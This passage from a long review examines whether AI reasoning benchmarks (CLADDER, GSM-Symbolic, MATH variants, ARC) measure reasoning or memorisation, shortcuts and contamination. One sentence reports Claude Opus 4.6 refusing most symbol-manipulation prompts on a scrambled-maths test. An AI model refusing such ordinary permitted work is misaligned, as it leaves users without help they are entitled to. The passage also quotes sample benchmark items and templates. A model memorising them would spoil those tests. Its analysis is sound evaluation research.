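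They tested the questions without the opening statement, which tells the reader to assume a self-contained world with no unmentioned causes, then without the description of the causal graph, and then without both. Across five frontier models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Strictly speaking, the shortened questions have no definite answer, because the same probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions under different graphs, as in the blood pressure example.

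But a reader can often guess the missing graph. Without its graph, the alarm question still gives the chance of ringing for each combination of the husband's and wife's choices, and the chance that the wife sets the alarm for each choice by the husband. It also mentions the "mediation effect through wife". Anyone who knows some statistics would reconstruct the same three arrows, and someone forced to answer yes or no would assume no hidden confounders. The small losses show that models don't need CLADDER's description of the graph, which is a weakness in the benchmark, but they don't show that the models ignore causal structure.

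A better test would keep the numbers and change the graph. If a model got both versions of the blood pressure question right, it would have to be using the graph, because everything else is identical.

Clarke and colleagues then removed only the first probability, only the second, or all the numbers. They expected accuracy to drop to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that.

Even a perfect causal reasoner would beat 50% if it had to answer without the missing information, so 50% is the wrong score to expect. Collider questions never depended on their numbers. In other questions, only one of two probabilities is missing, and the other is still informative. If a treatment's success rate is 86% and the rate without treatment is missing, the treatment probably helps. This kind of guess is right 75% of the time if both rates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, for the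 same reason that *x* alone gave 75% in the apple test with large numbers.

Such guesses are impossible once all the numbers are gone, so a score above chance must have another source. The model could be using CLADDER's tendency to make causes push in consistent directions, or ordinary knowledge about the subjects of the stories. Only the first would have to come from exposure to the generator. Repeating the deletion on questions with invented words such as "zory" and "gwet" would help separate the two explanations, because a model has no prior knowledge of how invented things affect each other. Training a simple classifier on the shortened questions, as the older studies did, would show how much information they still contain.

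Another way to test whether a model uses a number is to change it. Xu and colleagues added a sentence to CLADDER questions telling the model to suppose one of the probabilities was different, then recomputed the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 20%. A model that only compared the first two numbers would miss the change, so the drop fits the shortcut explanation. However, the models had to answer "yes" or "no" without showing any steps, and a question that contradicts itself halfway through is also harder for a model that does reason about it.

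Deleting a single word could sharply change GPT-5.2's accuracy. Clarke and colleagues ran the model 100 times on each version of several questions about how likely an event is overall. It answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with other variables, it was right only 8% of the time, but removing any one of several unimportant words brought its accuracy close to 100%.

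Such changes would not alter the answer of someone doing the calculation. But the experiment seems to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which gets 74.9% of these questions right, compared with 99.1% with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model may be making a rough estimate that small changes in wording can shift in either direction. That is a poor way to calculate a probability, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned CLADDER's patterns. If anything, a reliable learned rule should make its answers more consistent.

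### The puzzling scores on CounterBench

If a model can reason about causes, it should also do well on causal questions from another generator. Clarke and colleagues used the 1,200 generated questions in *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which describe chains of invented events that follow fixed rules. In a shortened version of one question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through further events to Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox. Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, which took them four hours.

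When Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, every GPT model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning switched on. The researchers conclude that high performance on CLADDER does not generalise.

Other researchers got much higher scores on CounterBench. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, and five other frontier models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. The prompt may account for much of the gap. Chen, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 89.4% with one that set out a procedure for working through the rules. With the plain prompt, some models gave the same answer to every question of a given type, which guarantees a score of 50%. These findings don't fully explain why GPT-5.5 did so badly with reasoning, but a model that can score above 80% clearly has more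 relevant ability than a score of 50% suggests.

The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, far above the GPT models in the same experiment. Its inputs don't include which event causes which, so it cannot have followed the chains of events. CounterBench must therefore have surface cues of its own, with a shortcut advantage of at least 29 points.

The most likely cues are logical words such as "not" and "or". In the sample questions that Chen, Singh and colleagues print, if every rule has only one event, or several together, causing another, then removing a cause breaks the chain and the answer is "no". A "yes" answer usually requires a rule containing "not" or "or", and the forest's inputs recorded whether a question contained these words. Oddly, the forest apparently learned this from CLADDER, where it scored only 48.6% on the most similar type of question. Clarke and colleagues call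 its CounterBench result surprising and do not identify the features responsible.

Their four open models also improved on CounterBench after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples, from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%. So some of what a model learns from CLADDER carries over, whether it is reasoning or a cue that both generators share. This weakens the claim that commercial models learned CLADDER's patterns from its published data, because if they had learned them in the same way as the open models, they should have beaten chance on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues infer that the commercial models do not rely on the features that carried over. The experiments with the forest and the open models therefore show how a high CLADDER score could arise, but not how GPT-5.5 gets one.

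### Checking formulas instead of answers

As Clarke and colleagues note, CLADDER's creators wrote in 2023 that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality", though they also claimed that their prompting method could bring out sound causal reasoning. Jin has since worked with He and colleagues on stricter scoring, which addresses the weakness of yes/no answers, that a model can get them right for the wrong reason. Their paper appeared in January 2026, nine months before the criticism, so it is not a reply.

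He and colleagues had models write a causal formula for each question. Because equivalent formulas can look quite different, a program searched for valid steps, using the do-calculus and ordinary probability theory, that would turn the model's formula into the correct one. On CLADDER questions, 73% to 94% of the formulas from four small models passed this check, compared with 57% to 88% when the formula had to match the reference exactly.

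One of the four, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote a valid formula 90% of the time. In the tests by Clarke and colleagues, the same model got only 55.7% of the yes/no answers right. The prompts and questions differed, but such a large gap suggests that a model can often translate a causal question into mathematics and still fail to answer it. A yes/no score can therefore understate the causal ability of a weak model, as well as overstate that of a model that uses shortcuts.

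## GSM-Symbolic: school maths problems with changed names and numbers

CLADDER accepts only "yes" or "no", so a model that compares the wrong numbers will often be right anyway. School maths problems ask for a number, which is much harder to guess, but a model may remember the answer. Researchers have therefore built perturbation benchmarks, which alter existing questions to see whether models' scores drop. GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. A model that has memorised the answers will fail the altered questions, but one that has memorised how to solve each question will still pass, because the same calculation works.

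### One problem as a program

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube, which is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

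For each question, the researchers marked the parts that could change, gave each a range of values, and added conditions that keep the problem sensible, for example that a division must come out whole. Here is Sophie's template as a small Python function, with the wording shortened:

```python
def toys(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    name = rng.choice(NAMES)
    child = rng.choice(["nephew", "cousin", "brother"])
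    x = rng.randrange(5, 100)         # blocks
    y = rng.randrange(5, 100)         # stuffed animals
    z = rng.randrange(5, 100)         # rings
    answer = rng.randrange(85, 200)   # balls
    total = x + y + z + answer
    question = (f"{name} has {x} blocks, {y} stuffed animals and "
                f"{z} rings for her {child}. A tube of balls brings "
                f"the total to {total}. How many balls are in it?")
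    return question, answer
```

This function can produce almost 99 million combinations of numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 variants from each of their 100 templates, which gave them 5,000 questions, or 50 altered copies of the original 100-question test.

### The original result

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples before every question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

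| Model | Original 100 questions | Average of the 50 altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b | 74.0 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names made little difference to scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied from copy to copy, with Gemma's best and worst more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

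They based this partly on a second experiment, in which they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a later attempt to repeat the tests on newer models, reports that GPT-4o's score fell to 63.0%. This effect is far bigger than any in the table, but it concerns distraction rather than memory of the original numbers.

### Which drops are larger than chance

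The original test has only 100 questions, so each is worth one point. A model that usually gets 80 of them right might get 77 or 83 with other numbers, just by luck. Gemma's scores on the altered copies typically lie about 3 points from their average, so luck could easily explain a drop of 3 or 4 points. Its actual drop of 7.9 points is harder to explain that way.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) checked this properly for 20 of the 25 models. It left out OpenAI's four models because of cost and practicality, and one other model because of technical problems.

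The 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, so their results aren't independent. A model that can't solve Sophie's problem will probably fail most of its 50 variants too. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which gives each template its own baseline difficulty and estimates how much the odds of a correct answer change from an original question to a variant. It compares Sophie's original with Sophie's variants, does the same for the other 99 templates, and combines the results. To see how far the estimate depended on the choice of templates, they repeated the analysis 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random from the list and allowing repeats. They counted a drop as significant if fewer than 2.5% of these runs showed an increase instead.

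Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at this threshold, so the drop is probably real for several of the eight. The other 12 models may also have dropped, because an analysis with 100 original questions would miss many small drops.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of numbers. In Sophie's problem, for example, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the template never produces a total below 100 or an answer below 85.

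The researchers measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms, which roughly counts the digits. Sophie's original question comes to 5.1, while a typical variant, with 52 of each toy and 298 in total, comes to 7.6. For four of the eight models, larger numbers went with significantly more mistakes. After the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers, four of the eight drops in accuracy were no longer significant. They argue that trouble with arithmetic shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning. Such trouble also isn't evidence that a model memorised answers.

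The drops also depended on how the eight worked examples were written. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats. One reworded the solutions, another divided them into "given", "to find" and "solution", and two asked for a short Python program that the computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the four formats. These models may have learned patterns tied to the usual GSM8K format, or they may be sensitive to formatting in general, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. One of the five, Llama 3 8B, did much worse on all questions with the reworded examples and often gave no answer, so the lack of a significant drop there doesn't show that the new format helped.

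Phi-2's accuracy still dropped significantly when it did the arithmetic itself, but not when it wrote a program to do it. The most likely explanation is that it knew what to calculate but made mistakes with larger numbers.

### Memorising an answer or a procedure

Even a perfect statistical analysis of GSM-Symbolic could not show whether a model already knew the templates. Consider three models that have all met Sophie's problem in training but learned different things from it:

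| What the model learned | Original question | New numbers | New situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is 14 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Subtract the three groups of toys from the total | right | right | wrong |
| How to work out a calculation from a story | right | right | right |

A new situation would be one where Sophie gives the blocks away before buying the balls, which bring her total to 62 toys. The blocks no longer count, so the answer is 62 − 8 − 9 = 45, but the memorised procedure still gives 14.

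GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers but keeps the situation the same, so it can identify the first model but can't separate the second from the third. One learned procedure solves all 50 variants of a template, and 100 such procedures solve the whole test. GPT-4o's almost identical scores are good evidence that it wasn't relying on memorised answers, but they don't show that the templates were new to it. Mirzadeh and colleagues' hypothesis has the same problem, because a model that reliably reproduced the right steps from its training data would show no drop in score.

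Some models do rely on memorised answers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark. On problems from the portion of MATH that developers may use to train models, MetaMath scored 32.3%, but only 7.3% after the researchers changed the numbers or other inessential details. On problems from the test portion, it scored 5.2% before the changes and 7.8% after. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared once it could no longer reuse the answers.

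### Altered questions with unaltered answers

Changing a question's numbers can expose a memorised answer only if the answer changes as well. Some generators don't ensure this. In *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025), a test built from American maths competitions, one problem asks for the angle between two lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. Its template uses only pairs of slopes that give 45 degrees, so a model that remembers "45" gets every variant right.

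Another template allows a different shortcut. Alicia and Beth cycle towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, and the task is to find how far from Alicia's city they meet. The general method is to divide the 45 miles in proportion to their speeds. But in every variant the two speeds add up to 30 miles per hour, so the answer is always 1.5 times Alicia's speed. A model could learn this rule from a few solved variants and ignore Beth's speed.

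In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), Gulati, Miranda and colleagues altered 100 problems from the Putnam competition for North American university students. They changed constants in 37 of the problems. In the other 63 they only renamed variables and rephrased the text, so the answers stayed the same. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the originals and scored 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered versions. If it was about equally good at both kinds of problem, it solved 15 or 16 of the 37 originals whose constants were changed, so failing the altered versions of all of those would lower its score by at most 16 points. It therefore probably also lost points on problems that were mathematically identical to the originals, perhaps because the new wording stopped it from recognising them or made them harder to follow.

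### Giving credit only when every variant is right

Yao and colleagues made up to five variants of each problem and scored the results in two ways. The loose score is the average share of variants that the model gets right. The strict score is the share of problems for which the model solves every variant. A remembered answer or a lucky guess will rarely be right for five variants, so a high strict score is good evidence that the model has a working procedure.

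The table shows percentage scores on AIME 2024, a demanding competition for secondary school students. Yao and colleagues could turn 24 of its 30 problems into templates.

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| Light-R1-7B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 |

Yao and colleagues attribute the gap between the original and strict scores to contamination and inconsistent reasoning. But the strict score would be lower even without contamination, because it requires up to five correct answers instead of one. If a model gets each variant right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only 77% of the time.

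The loose score is therefore the fairer comparison with the original. Light-R1 did as well with new numbers as with the old ones, so its low strict score comes from unreliable answers. Oat-Zero scored 11.7 points lower with new numbers, which suggests it had some familiarity with the published problems. On AIME 2025, its score fell by only 0.8 points. The smaller drop is consistent with exposure to the 2024 problems, but Oat-Zero's original score in 2025 was only 9.2%, so it had much less room to fall.

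An evaluator could separate memory from unreliability by asking the original question five times and giving credit only for five correct answers. If that score were much higher than the strict score, the original numbers would have to be easier or more familiar. Neither score can detect a memorised procedure, since it works for all five variants.

### Changing the method of solution

To catch a memorised procedure, a question must resemble a familiar one but need a different method. Huang and colleagues built such a test from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. The original method solves the "simple" version but not the "hard" one, and the answer changes in both. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, including these four (scores in percent):

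| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones. It would have shown no weakness if the researchers had changed only inessential details, as in GSM-Symbolic.

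In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the problem asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but with the second presenter in the middle. That is true of a third of consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of those ten it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

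O1-mini made a similar mistake on a problem that originally asked for all whole numbers satisfying an equation. The hard version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest solution. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly and then listed every solution.

Memorised methods explain only part of the drop. The students were supposed to write hard versions that need deeper understanding, and these would be more difficult even for a model that had never seen MATH. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. If 40% held for all of o1-mini's errors on the hard versions, memorisation would lower its score by about 9 points, roughly half of the drop. With so few errors inspected, the true share could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

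Another of their experiments avoids much of this problem by holding the difficulty constant. They gave models the same hard versions, this time preceded by the original problem and its solution. The larger commercial models solved many problems they had failed before, but failed many they had solved. For most models the net gain was under 5%. The new failures are direct evidence that a model can know a procedure and apply it where it doesn't belong. But here the procedure was in the prompt, and a model might be less likely to misapply one it had learned months earlier in training.

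In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) rewrote the 100 GSM8K questions behind GSM-Symbolic so that some rested on an impossible premise. O4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected to the premise only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise calculated a number. The instructions asked for a number, but the same models still objected more than 90% of the time when essential information was missing. They may have applied a familiar calculation without checking that it made sense, or they may have treated the premise as make-believe, which is a reasonable way to read many school maths problems.

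### Training on variants

A model can learn a benchmark's procedures without seeing any of its questions. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study "variant contamination", in which the training data contains semantic duplicates of test questions. They include questions with changed numbers. One of their examples gives the sum of five numbers as 8 and the sum of their squares as 16, and asks how large one of the numbers can be. The variant uses other letters and changes the sums to 10 and 20. By this definition, every GSM-Symbolic question is a variant of a GSM8K question. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and generated questions, so newer models may have trained on those too.

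Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. Their results show the difference between learning answers and learning procedures. When Olmo 3 trained on exact copies of half of the MBPP programming exercises, it improved by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other. When it trained on rewritten versions instead, the gains were 8.7 and 7.2 points. The exact copies seem to have taught it mostly particular solutions, and the rewritten ones something that carried over to new exercises. Each half had only about 210 exercises, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

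Rewritten questions don't always raise accuracy. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, most kinds of rewriting had little effect, and the most heavily rewritten puzzles lowered accuracy on the unseen half from 36.9% to 28.4%.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tried a more realistic amount of contamination, based on what they had found in Olmo's training data. They split the MuSR story puzzles in half and put four rewritten copies of each puzzle from one half into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through this set, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap arose because the clean version got worse late in training. The two Qwen models showed the advantage earlier, and their clean versions finished with scores no lower than they started with.

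Variant contamination is also hard to detect from a model's behaviour. A common method measures perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts a text, on the theory that it predicts familiar text better. Liang and colleagues trained models on variants of competition problems, then compared their perplexity on the original problems and on clean questions. Given a random pair of one contaminated and one clean question, perplexity identified the contaminated one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

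Liang and colleagues' own method did so 67% to 77% of the time. It has the model answer a question 50 times and measures how much its confidence in its least likely words varies between answers. They expect more variation on contaminated questions, because the model switches between following a remembered solution and working out a new one. The method is an improvement but would still wrongly flag or clear a model on many individual questions. It also needs the probability of each word, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

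### Scores of frontier models in 2026

Newer models cope well with many superficial changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presents AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 scrambled forms, such as text that snakes back and forth across the page. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Gemini still had some weak spots. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text snaked horizontally but 65% when it snaked vertically.

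This test shows less about memory than GSM-Symbolic does, because the underlying problems and answers stay the same. A model that can unscramble the text can still use an answer it remembers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how reliable models are, is closer to strict scoring. It ranks them by a form of pass<sup>4</sup>, which normally gives credit only when a model succeeds in all four attempts. Occasional slips and memorised answers both lower such a score, so a low score doesn't show which of them caused it.

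## ARC: grid puzzles whose conventions models already know

A model could solve all of GSM-Symbolic by memorising a hundred procedures. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, to prevent this by giving every puzzle a different rule. People write the puzzles by hand, so there is no seed to recover. But the designers have habits and conventions, and at least one leading model had learned some of them. It is still unclear how much this has raised scores.

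### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, but language models usually get a digit for each cell.

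Here is a pair in the style of a real task, number 543a7ed5, but much smaller:

```
input        output
8 8 8 8 8    3 3 3 3 3
8 6 6 6 8    3 6 6 6 3
8 6 8 6 8    3 6 4 6 3
8 6 6 6 8    3 6 6 6 3
8 8 8 8 8    3 3 3 3 3
```

In ARC's convention, 8 is cyan, 6 is magenta, 3 is green and 4 is yellow. The rule is to draw a green border around each magenta box and fill any hole in the box with yellow. The digits are arbitrary, and 6 could just as well stand for orange.

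The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and a yearly competition, publishes some tasks and holds others back. The public tasks include 400 for training, which teach the format and basic ideas such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025, also has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models over the internet, so those tasks could leak. It uses the private tasks for the final competition scores. Barring a leak, a model can't have memorised the answers to the hidden tasks, but it may have learned what ARC tasks tend to be like.

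### Green 3 and magenta 6

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was the model that called the number 3 green, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. When the foundation tested it in late 2025, it wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours match ARC's convention for those numbers. If the model had picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both. It probably didn't take the names from another common list either. In the standard numbering of text colours on computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

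*ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's technical report, describes this as a strong sign that ARC data are "well-represented in the underlying model". The organisers believe this familiarity helps models solve the tasks, but they could not measure how much or tell whether developers had intended it.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report for the benchmark's next version, describes how a developer could produce this familiarity. A model writes new ARC-style tasks and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could yield millions of tasks, which might cover the likely rules so densely that few hidden tasks would be really new to the model. The organisers believe frontier models have had this kind of dense exposure, intentionally or not.

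The excerpt from Gemini is weak evidence for that larger claim. ARC's colours appear in public code and discussions, so a model could pick up the convention without training on any synthetic puzzles. Familiarity also wasn't enough for a high score, since Gemini 3 Pro, the standard version of the model, got 31% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Rebuilding the source of the puzzles

People wrote the ARC tasks by hand, but researchers have since written programs that imitate them. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) presents a separate generator for each of the 400 public training tasks. For task 543a7ed5, the generator picks random sizes and positions for three boxes on a 15-by-15 grid, and tries again if they overlap. It then cuts holes in some boxes and draws the input and output together. To show that the generators cover the original dataset, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that reproduce every published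 example.

ARC-GEN also copies the original designers' habits, such as the number of boxes and the size of the grid. An earlier set of generators, RE-ARC, varies these by design. Moffitt tested both with solution programs from a third project, BARC, which covers 27% of the tasks. All the BARC programs worked on ARC-GEN's examples, but only 3.7% worked on RE-ARC's. A program can therefore solve the original examples perfectly while depending on features unrelated to the intended rule.

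Google used ARC-GEN in a 2025 contest for the shortest Python program that solves each task. With only a few examples per task, contestants could have stored the answers in their programs. ARC-GEN supplied 100,000 examples, about 250 per task, so a program that stored the answers would have been far too long to be competitive. But a program could still save space by assuming that every grid for task 543a7ed5 is 15 by 15, because ARC-GEN's grids for that task are all that size, like the originals.

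ARC-GEN makes new examples of known rules, but the hidden tasks have different rules, so a developer preparing for them needs tasks with new rules. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, took this approach and won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The runner-up scored 16.53%.

NVARC used large open models to break puzzles into concepts and generate a varied collection of new puzzles in stages. The team then trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on this collection. During the competition, the model trained further on each task's example pairs before answering, a method called test-time training. According to NVIDIA, the purpose was to do the slow reasoning beforehand, so that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". The winning entry was an ensemble that also included components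 based on a much smaller type of network, according to ARC Prize (2025).

CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle alone, so it can't learn which rules are common. It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC scored 20 points higher, but its model was about 50,000 times larger and had already trained on ordinary text, so the gap doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles helped.

### Reading the grid or knowing the likely rules

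Knowing that 3 is green might only help a model read the grid, for instance by letting it describe shapes in the words people use for them online. The hidden rules would then be as new to the model as to anyone else. But the model might also know which rules ARC's designers tend to choose. That could help it a great deal, because a few examples never fully determine a rule. In the small example above, the rule could be to fill holes with yellow or to put yellow in the middle of every grid. A model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles has good reason to try filling holes first.

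Some knowledge of this kind is legitimate, because people also expect rules about objects and holes, and the public training tasks exist partly to teach such ideas. But Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. A high score is much weaker evidence of that if the model has practised on millions of puzzles very similar to those in the test.

One way to investigate is to change how the grids are written. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which GPT-5.2 attempted the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as "!" for 0. Its accuracy on both was "substantially lower" than with digits. The researchers had already noticed models using unintended features of the numbers, and they conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have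 overfitted to ARC's usual encoding.

The result is good evidence that the encoding matters, but the drop could have other causes. Language models are trained on far more grids of digits than of punctuation, so the symbols might make the puzzles harder even for a model that had never been trained on ARC. The tasks were also public, and the unfamiliar symbols may have stopped GPT-5.2 from recalling particular solutions.

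Shuffling the digits would be a better test, because the model would still read ordinary numbers. Keeping 0 fixed in one run would also be useful, since 0 is usually the background and a model may rely on that separately from the other colours.

Developers of small networks built for ARC already shuffle colours in training. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which expands each puzzle into 1,000 versions by reassigning the colours at random and rotating or reflecting the grids. A network trained this way can't learn that 3 means green. The Tiny Recursive Model, which is trained this way and has 7 million parameters, still scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. So a system can do moderately well without the colour convention. Shuffling the colours doesn't stop it from learning which rules are common, because filling a hole is the same operation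 in any colour.

Even shuffling the digits wouldn't fully separate the two explanations. If the usual digits help a model recognise ARC, they may also lead it to try rules that are common in ARC, so shuffling them could lower the score by removing either kind of help.

A cleaner experiment, which nobody seems to have run, would use two groups of puzzles that people find equally hard, one with rules typical of ARC and the other with rules unlike them. The model would attempt both groups with the usual digits and with shuffled ones. Shuffling should lower the model's score by about the same amount in both groups if the convention only helps it read grids, and by more on the typical puzzles if the convention also leads it to likely rules. If the model did better on the typical puzzles even after shuffling, it would probably have learned something about ARC's rules that doesn't depend on recognising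 the digits.

### What ARC-AGI-3 changed

The foundation responded by replacing the puzzles with games. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a model sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and chooses one action at a time. It gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical successful human. The ratio is squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%.

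The designers tried to make knowledge of the public games less useful. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The hidden games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. To check that two games differed enough, the designers wrote a program that could solve both. If that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

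The foundation also refuses to report public-game scores on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. Another worry is the harness, the software around a model that presents the game and stores its notes. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a different game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. However, neither game was among the three used to build the harness, so the g
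ains evidently did carry over to at least one new game.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why later models still scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both kept mistaking unfamiliar games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing the wrong theory. Recognising a style hurt the models here because the resemblance was superficial. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode in which it had to describe its thinking, so they may not match how it played in the scored runs.

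The models also lost much of their reasoning between moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. It solved all six levels of a public game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.5 had mistaken the same game for a simulation of falling sand. Some of the earlier confusion may therefore have come from this loss of reasoning rather than a fixed tendency to see familiar games.

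But GPT-5.6 Sol could have been trained on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that hiding a game's name is not enough, because a model may recognise the game from how it looks or responds. Recognising a particular game is a more serious problem than knowing the colour convention, because the model may also know how to win it.

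Scores on the semi-private games are better evidence, and they have risen quickly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to save. With a harness that preserves its reasoning, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved. It also reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and that the winner scored 91.25%.

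Developers may have trained these commercial models on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation cannot rule this out. More is public about some competition entries, such as the system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). It is built on an open model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, without training on the test games. Its agents try a few actions to test a theory about the rules, then record in files which theories they have confirmed or ruled out. They work out how each test behaves while taking it, but that is the skill ARC-AGI-3 tests.

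## SLR-Bench: rule-finding puzzles answered by listing the examples

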